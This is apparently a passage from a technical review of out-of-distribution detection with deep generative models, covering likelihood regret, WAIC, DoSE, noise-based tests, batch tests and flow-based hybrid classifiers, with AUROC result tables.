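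1. Estimate the image's log-likelihood with the trained encoder and decoder.
2. Keep the decoder fixed and adjust the encoder by gradient ascent to maximise the lower bound on this one image's log-likelihood.
3. Estimate the log-likelihood again and subtract the first estimate.

The difference is the likelihood regret. It should be small for normal images, because the encoder already handles them well, and large for outliers. Adjusting the decoder too would let the model fit almost any image, and doing so lowered the AUROC on SVHN to 0.195.

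Likelihood regret measures how badly the trained encoder handles an image, rather than a ratio between two densities. The lower bound equals log p(x) minus the divergence between the encoder's distribution over z and the correct one. Changing the encoder affects only the divergence, so log p(x) cancels in the difference between the bounds before and after the change. If the encoder worked ideally on every input, the regret would be zero even for outliers, so the method depends on the encoder generalising poorly.

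The table gives the AUROC of the different scores on variational autoencoders. "Noisy copies" is the ratio of Ren and colleagues.

| Training set | Outliers | Likelihood | Regret | PNG | Noisy copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.201 | 0.988 | 0.946 | 0.924 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.193 | 0.875 | 0.912 | 0.265 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.465 | 0.714 | 0.641 | 0.447 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random noise | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.032 | 1.000 |
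| CIFAR-10 | Constant colour | 0.258 | 0.974 | 1.000 | 0.470 |

Regret is the only one of the four scores that stays well above 0.5 in every row, though it is not always the best. The PNG correction fails on random noise because the autoencoder's likelihood separates noise from photographs only about a third as widely as Glow's. Noise is also very hard to compress, so subtracting its large file size outweighs the small difference in likelihood. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the noisy-copies ratio does poorly because an autoencoder compresses the whole image into a few variables and does not model individual pixels closely.

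Regret needs no additional data, but it requires a separate optimisation for every test image. This took less than 0.3 seconds per image in the reported experiments and would take longer for larger models.

### Comparing layers of an autoencoder

*Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know* (Havtorn, Frellsen and colleagues, 2021) avoids this optimisation by comparing layers within a single model, a variational autoencoder with several layers of hidden variables, z₁ to z_L. The lowest layers mostly describe details such as edges, and the highest describe the content of the image.

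A model trained on FashionMNIST can reconstruct MNIST digits well when it uses all the layers. An experiment tested what the higher layers contribute by replacing the encoder's inferred values for the lowest layers with samples from the model given the higher ones. The reconstructed digits then looked increasingly like clothing. Normal images also lost some detail. In a model of celebrity faces, for example, sunglasses turned into ordinary glasses and then disappeared.

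The score measures this loss:

1. Compute the usual lower bound on the log-likelihood, with every layer inferred from the image.
2. Compute a second bound, with only the layers above k inferred from the image and the lowest k sampled given those above.
3. Subtract the second bound from the first.

A large difference suggests an outlier, because the image depends on details that its high-level description does not predict. As with regret, log p(x) cancels. The usual bound hides this information because it sums terms over all the hidden variables, and the lowest layers contain far more of them than the highest.

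Havtorn and colleagues criticise the noisy-copies method for using noise designed with knowledge of how the outliers differ, and the compression method for building assumptions about the data into the choice of compressor. Their score needs neither, and they report state-of-the-art results on a wide range of cases where likelihood is known to fail. But it also assumes that outliers share low-level features with normal images and differ in high-level ones.

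### Retests in 2026

Two groups recently used some of these corrections as baselines for new methods, and their tests included dataset pairs on which plain likelihood already works. Kim and Yoon used a residual flow, and Bomatter and colleagues used a model trained by flow matching. The table gives the AUROC of plain likelihood and the PNG correction for both models, and of the noisy-copies ratio for the residual flow.

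| Training set | Outliers | Residual flow, likelihood | Residual flow, PNG | Residual flow, noisy copies | Flow matching, likelihood | Flow matching, PNG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.026 | 0.794 | 0.851 | 0.105 | 0.782 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.635 | 0.625 | 0.702 | 0.496 | 0.615 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.997 | 0.991 | 0.964 | 0.980 | 0.729 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.582 | 0.574 | 0.183 | 0.728 | 0.224 |
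| CelebA | SVHN | 0.016 | 0.800 | 0.446 | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 0.979 | 0.341 | 0.087 | – | – |

Both corrections still help with the standard failure, CIFAR-10 against SVHN. But with the flow-matching model trained on CelebA, the PNG correction makes detection of SVHN even worse than plain likelihood, with an AUROC of 0.077. In 92% of random pairs of a house number and a face, the model saved more bits over PNG on the house number. PNG therefore compressed the house numbers too poorly, relative to the model, to serve as a reference.

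The residual flow had an AUROC of 0.800 on the same pair of data sets. Both groups compressed 32 × 32 pixel images with PNG, so the difference must come from the models or other implementation details. The training images and the compressor are evidently not enough to predict whether the correction will work.

The noisy-copies ratio fails badly when a model trained on MNIST is used to detect clothing, although plain likelihood does this almost perfectly. Neither the main model nor the reference was trained on clothing, so nothing ensures that the reference will fit it relatively well. Kim and Yoon changed 20% of the pixels for every pair of data sets, whereas Ren and colleagues tuned this rate on other outliers. Tuning might have improved the results, but it requires some idea of what the outliers will look like.

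## Ensembles and scores built from several statistics

Some detectors use several measurements of each input rather than correcting a single likelihood with a reference model. These measurements come either from separately trained copies of a model or from different quantities inside one model.

### Disagreement between models

Density models trained on the same data from different random starting points should agree about inputs like that data. Nothing in training makes them agree about outliers. Choi and colleagues used this disagreement in a score called WAIC, after the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion from Bayesian statistics:

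WAIC(x) = mean of log p_k(x) − variance of log p_k(x)

The mean and variance are taken over the models k in an ensemble, and a low score marks an outlier. In theory the models should be samples from a Bayesian posterior, but the researchers used five independently trained models instead.

Choi and colleagues did not expect WAIC to work on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. In a toy example, they fitted ten Gaussians to slightly different subsets of the same Gaussian data. WAIC was highest at the origin and fell steadily with distance, so it would rank the origin as the most normal point, even though the origin is far from the typical set. Yet with five Glow models trained on CIFAR-10, WAIC gave an AUROC of 1.000 on SVHN, compared with 0.075 for a single model's likelihood. On CelebA the AUROC rose from 0.756 to 0.997. The distance between an image's noise vector and the Gaussian shell, which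 does measure typicality, gave only 0.744 on SVHN and 0.229 on CelebA. Choi and colleagues presented the success of WAIC as a puzzle that still needed explaining.

Later groups could not reproduce the WAIC result. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* reports that, with five Glow models, SVHN's WAIC scores overlapped with or exceeded CIFAR-10's. Matching the original optimiser and stopping rule made no difference. In *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Morningstar, Ham and colleagues (2020) obtained an AUROC of 0.143 with five Glow models, even though their group included Alemi, a co-author of the WAIC paper. Bomatter and colleagues obtained 0.332 with five flow-matching models.

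The result may be so fragile because small differences between training runs could decide whether WAIC works. In the Glow experiments of Nalisnick and colleagues, a house number had a log-likelihood about 2,300 nats higher than a CIFAR-10 photograph. For WAIC to reverse this order, the variance across the models has to be at least 2,300 higher for the house number. If the models agreed perfectly on photographs, a standard deviation of 48 nats on house numbers would be enough, which is less than 1% of their log-likelihood.

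In the flow-matching ensemble, the variances for SVHN and CIFAR-10 largely overlapped. Bomatter and colleagues suspect that flow-matching models give more consistent likelihoods than Glow. The variance term probably still did some harm. For models trained on SVHN, WAIC detected CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 0.745, compared with 0.980 for likelihood alone. On five of the six pairs of data sets they tested, WAIC moved the AUROC towards 0.5, as adding a random number to the likelihood would.

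### Density of states estimation

The typicality test can miss an outlier that has an ordinary likelihood but unusual noise and volume terms. Suppose a flow gives normal images noise terms near −4,000 and volume terms near 1,000. An outlier with a noise term of −4,500 and a volume term of 1,500 has the same total, −3,000, so no test of the likelihood alone can detect it.

Morningstar and colleagues therefore fit a second density to several measurements at once. They call this density of states estimation, or DoSE, after the quantity in statistical physics that counts how many configurations of a system share a given energy. The method has six steps:

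1. Train a density model, holding out 10% of the training images.
2. Compute several statistics for each training image. For Glow, these are the log-likelihood, the noise term and the volume term.
3. Fit a one-dimensional density to each statistic by placing a small Gaussian bump on every training value and averaging the bumps. This is a kernel density estimate.
4. For a new image, find the estimated density of each statistic and add the logarithms. A low total marks an outlier.
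5. Compare the totals of training images with those of held-out images, to check that the model has not memorised its training data.
6. Choose a threshold that rejects an acceptable share of the held-out images.

Step 5 was necessary because both Glow and variational autoencoders memorised heavily until the researchers changed the training. Step 4 treats the statistics as independent, even though one is the sum of the other two. Another version replaces steps 3 and 4 with a one-class support vector machine, which uses all the statistics jointly to learn a boundary around most of the training data.

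The table gives the AUROC of both versions with Glow.

| Training set | Outliers | Likelihood | Typicality | DoSE, kernel | DoSE, support vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.064 | 0.870 | 0.973 | 0.955 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.914 | 0.848 | 0.976 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.520 | 0.548 | 0.569 | 0.571 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.990 | 0.970 | 0.988 | 0.962 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.404 | 0.634 | 0.861 | 0.949 |

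In the last row, CIFAR-10 images and faces have similar likelihoods, but when Morningstar and colleagues plotted the noise term against the volume term, the two groups were visibly separate. This difference disappeared when the terms were added together.

DoSE did much worse in the 2026 tests by Bomatter and colleagues. With a flow-matching model trained on CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 0.802 on SVHN and 0.432 on CelebA. Plain likelihood also fell on CelebA, from 0.914 to 0.496, so the cause may be the model or how each group prepared the faces. Bomatter and colleagues shrank the faces to 32 × 32 pixels. They warn that enlarging the CIFAR-10 images instead blurs them and makes the task trivial. They cite a diffusion-based detector whose AUROC on CIFAR-10 and CelebA dropped from 0.999 to 0.502 when its developers switched from enlarging the CIFAR-10 images to shrinking the faces.

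### Testing the noise

Bomatter and colleagues discard the likelihood and examine the noise vector that their flow-matching model produces when run backwards from an image. If the flow is perfect, normal images become standard Gaussian noise, so the 3,072 values from a single image should look like independent draws from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. That is enough values to test one image at a time.

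The Anderson–Darling statistic measures whether the values have the right distribution. With the values sorted as z₁ ≤ z₂ ≤ … ≤ z_D and Φ the cumulative distribution function of the Gaussian, it is

A = −D − Σ ((2i − 1)/D) [ln Φ(z_i) + ln(1 − Φ(z_{D+1−i}))]

A wrong mean, a wrong variance or a distorted shape makes A large. But sorting discards the position of each value, so A would be the same even if all the large values were in one corner of the image.

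To fill this gap, the researchers measure correlation in the noise. They use its power spectrum, which gives the power at each spatial frequency. For independent Gaussian values, these powers follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean. The researchers therefore divide the standard deviation of the powers by their mean, which should give about 1. Patterns in the noise concentrate the power in a few frequencies and raise the ratio. For example, it would be 3 if a tenth of the frequencies shared all the power equally. Unlike the Box–Pierce test of Wang and colleagues, this measure doesn't require choosing which separations between pixels to compare.

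The method combines the two statistics by finding, for each statistic, the fraction of held-out normal images with a lower value than the test image. It uses the larger fraction as the score, so an image is suspicious if either statistic is unusually high.

The score needs one more correction before it can control false alarms. If the statistics are independent, rejecting every image with a score above 0.95 would reject 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, of normal images. Bomatter and colleagues therefore split the held-out images in half. They use one half to compute the fractions and the other to find the threshold that the combined score exceeds at the desired rate α. For n held-out images, they prove that the true false-alarm rate is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

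α + 4√(ln(4/δ)/n) + √(ln(2/δ)/n)

This guarantee is loose for realistic n. With 5,000 held-out images, α = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, it only limits the false-alarm rate to about 20%, and lowering the limit to 6% would take about a million images. In practice, the measured rate on CIFAR-10 test images stayed close to the target. A poor flow does not affect the guarantee, but it can make the test miss more outliers.

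The table gives the AUROC of each method, all using the same flow-matching architecture.

| Training set | Outliers | Likelihood | WAIC | Typicality | DoSE | Noise test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.332 | 0.790 | 0.802 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.450 | 0.421 | 0.432 | 0.671 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.745 | 0.954 | 0.984 | 0.986 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.736 | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.996 |
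| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.609 | 0.688 | 0.717 | 0.910 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.449 | 0.656 | 0.776 | 0.986 |

The noise test is the only method clearly above 0.5 in every row, but its AUROC of 0.671 on CelebA faces is still weak. Typicality and DoSE fall below chance on the faces because the faces' likelihoods cluster within the wide range of likelihoods for CIFAR-10 images. Most of the improvement comes from the new statistics rather than from how they are combined. When the researchers combined the same two statistics using DoSE's kernel densities, the AUROC was still 0.915 on SVHN and 0.615 on CelebA.

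They also tested the CIFAR-10 model on CIFAR-10-C, a set of test images with 19 kinds of artificial damage. The table shows the AUROC for some of these and the average over all 19.

| Damage | Likelihood | Typicality | DoSE | Noise test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Pixelation | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Snow | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| Gaussian noise | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
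| Gaussian blur | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Fog | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Reduced contrast | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Average of 19 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.85 |

The two statistics complement each other. The Anderson–Darling statistic was better at detecting changes in brightness, while the spectrum was better at detecting pixelation and motion blur.

The noise test can also raise false alarms on normal CIFAR-10 photographs that contain a large patch of constant background. The patch remains visible in the noise, so the Anderson–Darling statistic flags the image. Bomatter and colleagues suspect that the network architecture causes this. Across the CIFAR-10 test set, however, they found no strong relation between the score and compressed file size, though they did for likelihood, typicality and DoSE.

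The theory behind the test guarantees only that a perfect flow does not turn outliers as a group into standard Gaussian noise. Depending on the flow, an individual outlier may still produce noise that looks ordinary. A Gaussian is unchanged by rotation, so adding a random rotation to the noise end of a flow would not affect its fit or any of its likelihoods. But the rotation would scramble the patterns in a house number's noise, and the values would look like independent Gaussian draws except for their overall size. The test therefore relies on real networks preserving some of an image's layout in the noise. They evidently do, since the house numbers that the spectrum flagged had strong checkerboard patterns in their noise.

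### Testing whole batches

When a batch of inputs comes from the same source, a detector can compare average scores, which vary less than individual ones. Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026), in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, do this with many likelihoods from one model. A probabilistic circuit is a density model built from simple one-variable distributions by repeatedly taking weighted averages (sum nodes) and multiplying distributions over separate variables (product nodes). Every node is a distribution over some subset of the variables, so the circuit gives likelihoods for parts of an input as well as for the whole.

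The method collects the likelihoods from m chosen nodes into a vector L(x). It averages this vector over a batch of T inputs and measures the distance from μ, the average that the circuit itself predicts. Even a normal batch will be some distance from μ by chance, so the method rejects a batch only if the distance exceeds

√( tr(Σ)/T + (z/T)√(2 tr(Σ²)) )

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of L(x) under the circuit, and z is 1.645 for a target false-alarm rate of 5%. For circuits with a suitable structure, one can compute μ and Σ exactly, without held-out data or sampling. The threshold formula is an approximation, and the false-alarm rate on batches drawn from the circuit itself was slightly above target, at about 6% to 7% on tabular data.

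The researchers trained a circuit on one class of a data set and used other classes as outliers. The table shows the fraction of batches rejected, averaged over five tabular data sets. It includes maximum mean discrepancy, a general test for whether two samples come from the same distribution.

| Batch size | Batches | Circuit nodes | Mean discrepancy | Typicality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Outliers | 0.040 | 0.028 | 0.119 |
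| 1 | Normal | 0.037 | 0.023 | 0.050 |
| 10 | Outliers | 0.716 | 0.681 | 0.352 |
| 10 | Normal | 0.065 | 0.071 | 0.048 |
| 100 | Outliers | 0.987 | 0.979 | 0.608 |
| 100 | Normal | 0.086 | 0.166 | 0.091 |
| 1,000 | Outliers | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.851 |
| 1,000 | Normal | 0.178 | 0.807 | 0.753 |

The method is useless for single inputs, where it rejects outliers hardly more often than normal inputs. Its lead over mean discrepancy at moderate batch sizes is also uncertain. In a separate comparison of node types, apparently with the same choice of nodes, Bhumika K and colleagues report detection rates of only 0.369 for batches of 10 and 0.918 for batches of 100.

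False alarms rise with batch size because a large batch reveals even small errors in the circuit. On full-sized MNIST images, which are harder to model, the method rejected 82.3% of normal batches of 1,000. The other methods have the same problem here because the experiment used samples from the circuit as their reference instead of real held-out data. The original typicality test uses real validation images, which would compensate for much of the model's error.

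Keeping the nodes separate can show which variables have shifted. When a circuit trained on the digit 0 received a batch of 8s, the nodes with the largest discrepancies covered the centre of the image, where an 8 has strokes and a 0 does not.

### What the choice of statistics assumes

Zhang and colleagues proved that any score has some outliers it cannot detect. This also applies to a combination of statistics, because the combination is itself a score. Choosing which statistics to combine amounts to guessing how outliers will differ from normal inputs.

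*Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests* (Bergamin, Mattei and colleagues, 2022) combines the typicality test with Rao's score statistic, gᵀI⁻¹g. The vector g is the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the model's parameters, and I is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how such gradients normally vary. The statistic is large when an input's gradient is large in directions where gradients normally vary little.

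They use a standard Gaussian, whose mean is the only parameter, to show that each test can miss outliers the other detects. For this model, the score statistic for two inputs is ‖x₁ + x₂‖². Suppose both inputs are Gaussian samples with every negative coordinate made positive. Their distances from the origin are unchanged, so the typicality test does not flag them. But the coordinates no longer cancel when added, and in 3,072 dimensions the score statistic rises from about 6,100 to about 10,100, an increase of about 25 standard deviations. For a single input at the origin, the score statistic is 0, the most normal value possible, while the typicality test easily rejects the input.

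Bergamin and colleagues convert each statistic to a p-value, the fraction of normal validation images with a more extreme value. They then combine the p-values with Fisher's method, which adds their logarithms. Two independent p-values of 0.05 combine to 0.017. With a PixelCNN++ trained on FashionMNIST, the AUROC on MNIST was 0.831 for typicality, 0.882 for the score statistic and 0.937 for the combination. But the combination beat both of its components in only six of ten comparisons, five with models on this pair and five with models on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. For one Glow model, the score statistic alone had an AUROC of 0.911, and combining it with typicality, which had an AUROC of 0.481, reduced this to 0.860.

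Adding more statistics as a precaution can therefore make detection worse. Morningstar and colleagues tested this by adding random numbers to DoSE's scores for FashionMNIST against MNIST. Even 300,000 of them lowered the AUROC by only 0.04, and the researchers suggest that there may be little need to choose statistics carefully. But that many random numbers add a spread of nearly 400 nats to the total, so the original gap between clothing and digits must have been very large. A handful of useless statistics could hide a gap of one or two nats. Misleading statistics, which always give outliers the most normal value, made detection noticeably worse once there were about 100 of them, or about 20 for the support vector version.

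In the circuit experiments, adding statistics that looked useful also made detection worse. Adding the likelihoods of product nodes to those of the input and sum nodes cut the detection rate for batches of 10 from 0.369 to 0.177.

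## Classifiers built on normalizing flows

The density models in the previous sections do not classify anything, so a system that uses one to reject outliers still needs a separate classifier. In *Hybrid Models with Deep and Invertible Features*, Nalisnick and colleagues get both from a single normalizing flow. A linear classifier predicts the class y from the flow's noise vector f(x). The joint log-density is

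log p(x, y) = log p(y|f(x)) + log p_noise(f(x)) + log |det J_f(x)|

The first term is the class prediction, and the other two sum to log p(x). One pass through the network computes all three exactly, whereas earlier deep hybrids had to approximate p(x).

### Weighting the density term

Training on this sum tends to give a poor classifier because the density terms are much larger than the classification term. For a 32 × 32 colour image, an improvement of 0.01 bits per dimension raises the log-likelihood by 0.01 × 3,072 = 30.7 bits, or about 21 nats. With ten balanced classes, a model that ignores the label and gives every class a probability of 0.1 loses at most ln 10 = 2.3 nats. A barely noticeable improvement in density can outweigh that loss.

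Nalisnick and colleagues instead maximise

log p(y|x) + λ log p(x)

with a small weight λ. If λ = 1/D, where D is the number of input values, the density term becomes an average per dimension. They also interpret a small λ as a form of regularisation. The volume term rewards a flow for magnifying small changes in the input, so reducing its weight should make the classifier less sensitive to them.

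The table shows the effect of λ. The outliers are NotMNIST images of letters for the MNIST models and CIFAR-10 photographs for the SVHN models.

| Training set | λ | Classification error | Bits per dimension, normal | Bits per dimension, outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0 | 0.67% | 81.80 | 87.74 |
| MNIST | 0.01/D | 0.73% | 1.83 | 5.84 |
| MNIST | 1/D | 2.22% | 1.26 | 6.13 |
| MNIST | 10/D | 4.01% | 1.25 | 6.17 |
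| SVHN | 0 | 4.26% | 15.40 | 15.20 |
| SVHN | 0.1/D | 4.86% | 3.35 | 7.06 |
| SVHN | 1/D | 5.23% | 2.40 | 6.16 |
| SVHN | 10/D | 7.27% | 2.23 | 7.03 |

With λ = 0, the network still defines a density, but a useless one. A small weight improves it enormously and costs little accuracy.

The rejection rule seems to need a larger weight on natural images. When the model rejects an input, it outputs the class proportions, which have an entropy of about 2.3 nats for MNIST and slightly less for SVHN. On NotMNIST, the average entropy of the predictions was 2.300 even with the smallest weight, so the rule must have rejected nearly every letter. On CIFAR-10, the average was 2.143 with the largest weight but only 1.153 with the smallest, so with the smallest weight the rule rejected at most about half of the photographs.

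The natural-image test also used the easy direction, since flows trained on SVHN give CIFAR-10 images low likelihood even without a classifier. Nalisnick and colleagues acknowledge that their rule may fail in other settings. In *Hybrid Models for Open Set Recognition*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020) tested the hard direction by reimplementing the model and training it on CIFAR-10. Even with the classifier, the model gave SVHN images higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images.

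The density also lets the hybrid learn from unlabelled inputs, which can still contribute their log p(x) to training. With only 1,000 labelled MNIST digits, the hybrid had an error of 6.61%. Adding the remaining digits without labels, along with two standard techniques for learning from unlabelled data, reduced this to 0.99%. In a study of flight delays, Nalisnick and colleagues trained on 5 million flights and tested on the next 100,000. The later flights had lower density, which correctly indicated that the data had changed.

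### One density per class

A flow can also classify without a separate linear layer. Each class y gets its own Gaussian in the noise space, with centre μ_y, and Bayes' theorem turns the class densities into class probabilities. The volume term is the same for every class, so it cancels. If the classes are equally common and the Gaussians have the same round shape, the model picks the class whose centre is closest to f(x).

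Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, trained a version of Glow this way. When they maximised the likelihood alone, its accuracy was 96.9% on MNIST but only 56.8% on CIFAR-10. Giving classification more weight raised the CIFAR-10 accuracy to 83.2% but worsened the density from 3.47 to 3.54 bits per dimension, a loss of about 149 nats per image. Reserving a few of the noise dimensions for the class gave slightly better results, 84.0% accuracy at 3.53 bits per dimension.

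Such a model cannot reliably recognise an image paired with the wrong label as an outlier. A log-likelihood gap of about 14 nats between the best class and the others is enough for 99.999% confidence, but log-likelihoods vary far more than that from one image to the next. Fetaya and colleagues found that the likelihoods of test images had almost the same distribution under the correct class as under the most likely wrong class.

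They also blended pairs of images from different classes, pixel by pixel. On MNIST, the likelihood dropped sharply for blends between the two digits, as it should. On CIFAR-10, the blends had slightly higher likelihood on average than the real photographs. Every blend from all 1,179 pairs passed a likelihood threshold that 21.4% of real test images failed.

To find out why the two data sets differ, the researchers replaced the black backgrounds of MNIST digits with greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs. The classifier was still 98% accurate, so the digits were as easy to recognise as before, but blends of these images again had high likelihood. The problem must therefore come from variation in the images that is unrelated to their class.

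Even a nearly perfect density model can be vulnerable to deliberate attacks. Fetaya and colleagues prove this with an example based on the volume of high-dimensional balls. In 3,072 dimensions, a ball of radius 1.01 has about 2 × 10¹³ times the volume of a ball of radius 1. In the example, class A lies almost entirely in the thin shell between these radii, with one millionth of its probability inside the smaller ball. Class B lies mostly further out, with one billionth of its probability inside the smaller ball. A model that spreads class A evenly over the larger ball is almost exactly right, but it puts far too little of class A in the smaller one. An attacker can move nearly any class A input inwards by at most 0.01, and the model will then assign it to class B with 99.995% confidence. The move also raises the input's density under the model, so a threshold that rejects low-likelihood inputs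 won't detect the attack.

### Preventing the classes from merging

*Training Normalizing Flows with the Information Bottleneck for Competitive Generative Classification* (Ardizzone et al., 2020) explains why likelihood training gives such poor accuracy. This training pulls each f(x) towards the centre of its own class but does not push it away from the other centres, so the centres tend to drift together until the flow models all the images as one group.

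Their solution comes from the information bottleneck, a principle for learning a representation Z of an input X that reveals as much as possible about the label Y and as little as possible about everything else in X. It minimises I(X, Z) − βI(Y, Z), where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. A flow is invertible, so Z reveals X completely and I(X, Z) is infinite. The researchers make it finite by adding noise to the pixels, with a standard deviation of about a quarter of a brightness level. They prove that, for small noise, the objective is equivalent to minimising the average of

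−log p(x) − β log p(y|x)

Setting β = 1 gives ordinary likelihood training. Dividing the objective by β gives the weighted objective of Nalisnick and colleagues with λ = 1/β, so the two groups derived the same trade-off in different ways.

The table gives the results on CIFAR-10. The last four columns show the AUROC of the single-image typicality test on colour-rotated CIFAR-10 images, coloured line drawings, slightly noisy CIFAR-10 images, and ImageNet photographs.

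| β | Error | Bits per dimension | Rotated colours | Drawings | Noise | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (density only) | – | 4.80 | 0.707 | 0.857 | 0.911 | 0.558 |
| 1 | 61.75% | 4.81 | 0.707 | 0.833 | 0.910 | 0.558 |
| 3,072 | 10.27% | 5.25 | 0.788 | 0.673 | 0.772 | 0.546 |
| ∞ (classification only) | 8.72% | 17.27 | 0.570 | 0.903 | 0.502 | 0.544 |

An ordinary residual network (ResNet) with the same number of parameters had an error of 6.51%. With β = 3,072, the flow lost some accuracy, but its confidence matched its accuracy more closely. When Ardizzone and colleagues grouped predictions by confidence, the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any group was 3 percentage points for the flow and 29 for the ResNet. Outlier detection improved for rotated colours but got worse for drawings and noise, and no setting did much better than guessing on ImageNet photographs.

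*Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification* (Mackowiak, Köthe and colleagues, 2020) scaled the method up to full-sized ImageNet photographs with 1,000 classes. Its flow has a similar layout to ResNet-50, a standard classifier, but needs about twice the parameters and computation. The paper scales β differently, so its β values are not comparable with those above. The last column gives the typicality test's average AUROC for detecting 15 kinds of image damage.

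| β | Accuracy | Bits per dimension | AUROC on damaged images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (density only) | – | 2.59 | 0.775 |
| 1 | 67.3% | 4.34 | 0.756 |
| 2 | 71.7% | 6.14 | 0.736 |
| 4 | 73.7% | 8.72 | 0.708 |
| 8 | 74.6% | 12.35 | 0.659 |
| 32 | 76.2% | 22.68 | 0.558 |
| ∞ (classification only) | 76.3% | 47.01 | 0.442 |
| ResNet-50 | 77.4% | – | – |

For β = 1, Mackowiak and colleagues report an average of 0.679, but their 15 separate results average 0.756, the figure used here. With that correction, detection gets steadily worse as accuracy improves.

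The flow that comes within about one percentage point of ResNet-50's accuracy is therefore no longer useful for detecting damaged images. Its density estimate is also far worse than a uniform guess, which scores 8 bits per dimension. Results also depend on the type of damage. With β = 1, the AUROC was 0.953 for Gaussian noise but 0.330 for snow.

Some other expected benefits did not appear at this scale. The flows were no more accurate than ResNet-50 on damaged images, although their predictions were less certain. Changes to the image could still fool them, but had to be about twice as large.

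These classifiers all use coupling layers from before 2020. According to *Image Generation Models* (2026), interest in flows declined around 2021 to 2022 as diffusion models and transformers produced better images. Interest revived in 2025, when a team at Apple introduced TARFLOW, a flow built from transformer blocks. TARFLOW is an image generator, so its success does not show whether newer flows would make better classifiers.

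### Flows on shared features

Flows trained on pixels tend to learn local patterns that most images share. Zhang, Li and colleagues avoid this by fitting the flow to features. In their model, OpenHybrid, an ordinary encoder network reduces each image to 512 features. A classifier and a residual flow both take these features as input, and all three parts are trained together to minimize the sum of the classification loss and the flow's bits per dimension. The model rejects an image if the density the flow computes for its features is too low.

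They tested OpenHybrid on open set recognition, where some classes of a data set are missing from training and serve as the outliers. For MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, they trained on six classes and held out four. For TinyImageNet, they trained on 20 and held out 180. The table gives the AUROC of OpenHybrid, of an ordinary classifier's confidence, and of their version of the invertible hybrid by Nalisnick and colleagues.

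| Data set | Confidence | Invertible hybrid | OpenHybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.978 | 0.643 | 0.995 |
| SVHN | 0.886 | 0.559 | 0.947 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.677 | 0.583 | 0.950 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.577 | 0.520 | 0.793 |

The invertible hybrid does worse than plain confidence on every data set. OpenHybrid also did well on the standard failure case, CIFAR-10 against SVHN, with an AUROC of 0.998. The residual flow that Kim and Yoon fitted to pixels fails on this pair, so the difference comes from the features rather than the type of flow. OpenHybrid's AUROC was 0.951 with CIFAR-100 as the outliers.

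OpenHybrid computes p(h), the density of the encoder's features, rather than the density of the image. The encoder can discard information, so an outlier can end up with the same features as a normal image. Joint training also lets the encoder keep raising the density by shrinking the features, without learning anything about the images. For example, halving all 512 features raises their log-density by 512 × ln 2, or about 355 nats, and the classifier can compensate by doubling its weights. In a flow on pixels, the volume term cancels any such gain.

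### A claim of perfect detection

Cao and Zhang (2022), in *Deep Hybrid Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, say it is a mistake to use p(h) in place of p(x). They keep the same basic design but add spectral normalization, which limits how much each layer can stretch its input. They intend this to keep the encoder from changing distances and volumes much, so that p(h) ≈ p(x). They report the following AUROCs, averaged over ten training runs.

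| Training set | Outliers | Ordinary classifier | Flow, no normalization | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.923 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.868 | 0.951 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.862 | 0.989 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.806 | 0.945 | 1.000 |
| CLINC150 (user requests) | Out-of-scope requests | 0.975 | 0.991 | 1.000 |

Classification accuracy was slightly higher than the ordinary classifier's in every case. Without spectral normalization, results varied between runs, from perfect detection to an AUROC below 0.9.

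The theory does not explain these results well. Small changes in distance multiply across dimensions. Cao and Zhang estimate that a network of ten tightly constrained blocks would change volumes by a factor of only 1.14 if the data vary in three dimensions, but the same formula gives a factor of about 93 for 100 dimensions. Their proof also requires a stretching limit below 1 for each block, but they set the limit to 6 for the image classifier because, they argue, their method overestimates how much convolutional layers stretch. Preserving volumes exactly would not be desirable either. Cao and Zhang note that such an encoder would do little more than rotate the input, which would make outliers impossible to detect.

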